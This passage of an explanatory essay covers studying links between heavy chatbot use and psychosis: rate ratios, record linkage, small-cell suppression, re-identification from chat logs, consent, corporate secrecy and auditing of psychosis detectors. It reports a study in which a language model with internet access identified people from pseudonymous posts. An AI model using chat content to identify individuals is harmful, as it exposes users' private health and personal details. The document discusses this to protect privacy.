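Heavy night users had 20 cases per 100,000 people and other users had five, a ratio of 4. The ratio's 95% confidence interval is about 2.2 to 7.4, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Reverse causation is a likely explanation, because people often stop sleeping before a psychotic episode. The agency could send a follow-up query comparing each patient's months of heavy and light use, but such self-controlled designs have the same weakness if early symptoms increase use.

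The conversations stay at the company and the medical notes at the hospitals. This arrangement is less private than Sentinel, because the linkage centre receives coded information about individuals. Cryptographic methods can produce the same totals without revealing the labels to any centre, but they are slower and harder to set up.

Matching would also be incomplete. Some people use chatbots without an account, under a false name or on a relative's login. If people in early psychosis were more likely to hide their identity, the query would miss cases among heavy users and the ratio would be too low. Companies would have to agree on a common format as well. The FTC had to ask each company how it defines a chat session, since one company might count as three sessions what another counts as one.

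No chatbot company appears to take part in such a system. A country with national health records, such as Denmark, could try it first with volunteers who agree to let researchers match their chatbot accounts to those records.

### Can these data stay private?

Even the totals in the table could expose someone. Only one heavy night user in South had a first episode of psychosis. A neighbour who knew that a local ChatGPT user had been in hospital with psychosis might guess that he was the person counted, and so learn that he used ChatGPT heavily at night. Agencies prevent this with *small-cell suppression*, which means withholding counts small enough to identify individuals. The US Medicare programme withholds counts from 1 to 10. Under that rule, the agency could not publish the number of cases among heavy users in any of the three regions, but it could publish the total of 12.

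Suppression fails if readers can recover the hidden number by subtraction. If the agency published the total of 12 and the counts for North and Central, anyone could work out that South had one case. Readers can also subtract the result of one query from another. If one query covers people aged 18 to 24 and the next covers people aged 18 to 25, the difference is the count for 25-year-olds. Someone has to check each new query against the results already released.

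Chat logs are much harder to protect than totals. Even after names and addresses are removed, people can be identified by what they tell chatbots about their lives. For example, a user might mention that she is a 34-year-old nurse from a town of 50,000 and that her twin died. The town might have 600 people of that age, a dozen of them nurses, and probably only one of those nurses has lost a twin, so her colleagues would recognize her at once.

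Even strangers can now identify people from pseudonymous text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model internet access and had it identify people from pseudonymous posts and interview transcripts. It did so with high precision, matching work that would take a human investigator hours. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), which reviewed 28 documents from six chatbot developers, likewise concludes that removing personal details does not eliminate the risk, because the rest of a conversation can still identify someone.

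This is a strong argument against publishing logs, but not against all research on them. Moore and colleagues removed identifiers and did not release their logs in full. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used conversations that people had sold to a data company. Only authorised researchers could open the files, on secure systems, and they reported only aggregate results. A regulator could go further by making researchers work on a computer from which they cannot copy anything, and by having staff check every table before releasing it. Contracts should also forbid attempts to identify anyone.

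Consent is harder to get when the user is ill. A man in a manic episode might donate his conversations to prove that he has discovered a new law of physics, then regret it after he recovers. A woman who believes that people are watching her will probably refuse. Researchers could ask once a patient is well enough to decide, and ask again some months later. But if they study only people who recover, they will miss those who stay ill or die. Relatives can sometimes share the chat logs of someone who has died, as they can medical records, although the logs may contain things that person hid from them.

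Protecting donors' anonymity can also conflict with their right to withdraw their data. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their ChatGPT histories, and its consent form warned that histories could not be deleted on request. That is reasonable for a study of healthy adults, but if donors may have been unwell when they agreed, it would be better for an independent body to keep the link for a year so that they could still withdraw.

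### Confidentiality and self-interest

Companies can fairly refuse to hand conversations to anyone who asks, since users expect privacy. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold aggregate figures. The number of 18- to 24-year-olds who used ChatGPT in May reveals nothing about any individual user, and neither does a detector's false-alarm rate. User numbers could help competitors, but OpenAI already announces its weekly user total when it suits the company. Companies have a better case for keeping a detector's exact rules secret, because people could learn to evade it, but they can publish error rates without publishing the rules.

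Secrecy also helps companies avoid disclosing bad news. A company has nothing to disclose about psychosis among its users if it never looks for it. If it does look, it can choose how to define psychosis, which week to measure and when to stop publishing the results. Stein and colleagues note that in other industries, promises of full confidentiality have led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. Gambling researchers have the same difficulty with operators' data.

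Outside researchers can also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI supported the Stanford log study with a gift and computing credits. The findings are unfavorable to OpenAI's models, so there is no sign that this support biased the study, but a regulator should not have to rely on research that the companies help to fund.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized data on adverse events with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. The data would include borderline cases, such as worrying patterns of use with no reported harm, because these could reveal early warning signs. They also want companies to publish their safety experiments whatever the result. These requests are sensible, but voluntary commitments would not affect the least cooperative companies.

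Auditors could check a company's figures without taking over its monitoring. To measure false alarms, they could read a random sample of 500 flagged conversations in a secure room. Missed cases are harder to measure because they are rare. If one unflagged user in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis, auditors would have to read 10,000 unflagged users' conversations to expect to find one case. They could search more efficiently by reading conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, where many of the missed cases are likely to be, along with a smaller random sample of the rest.
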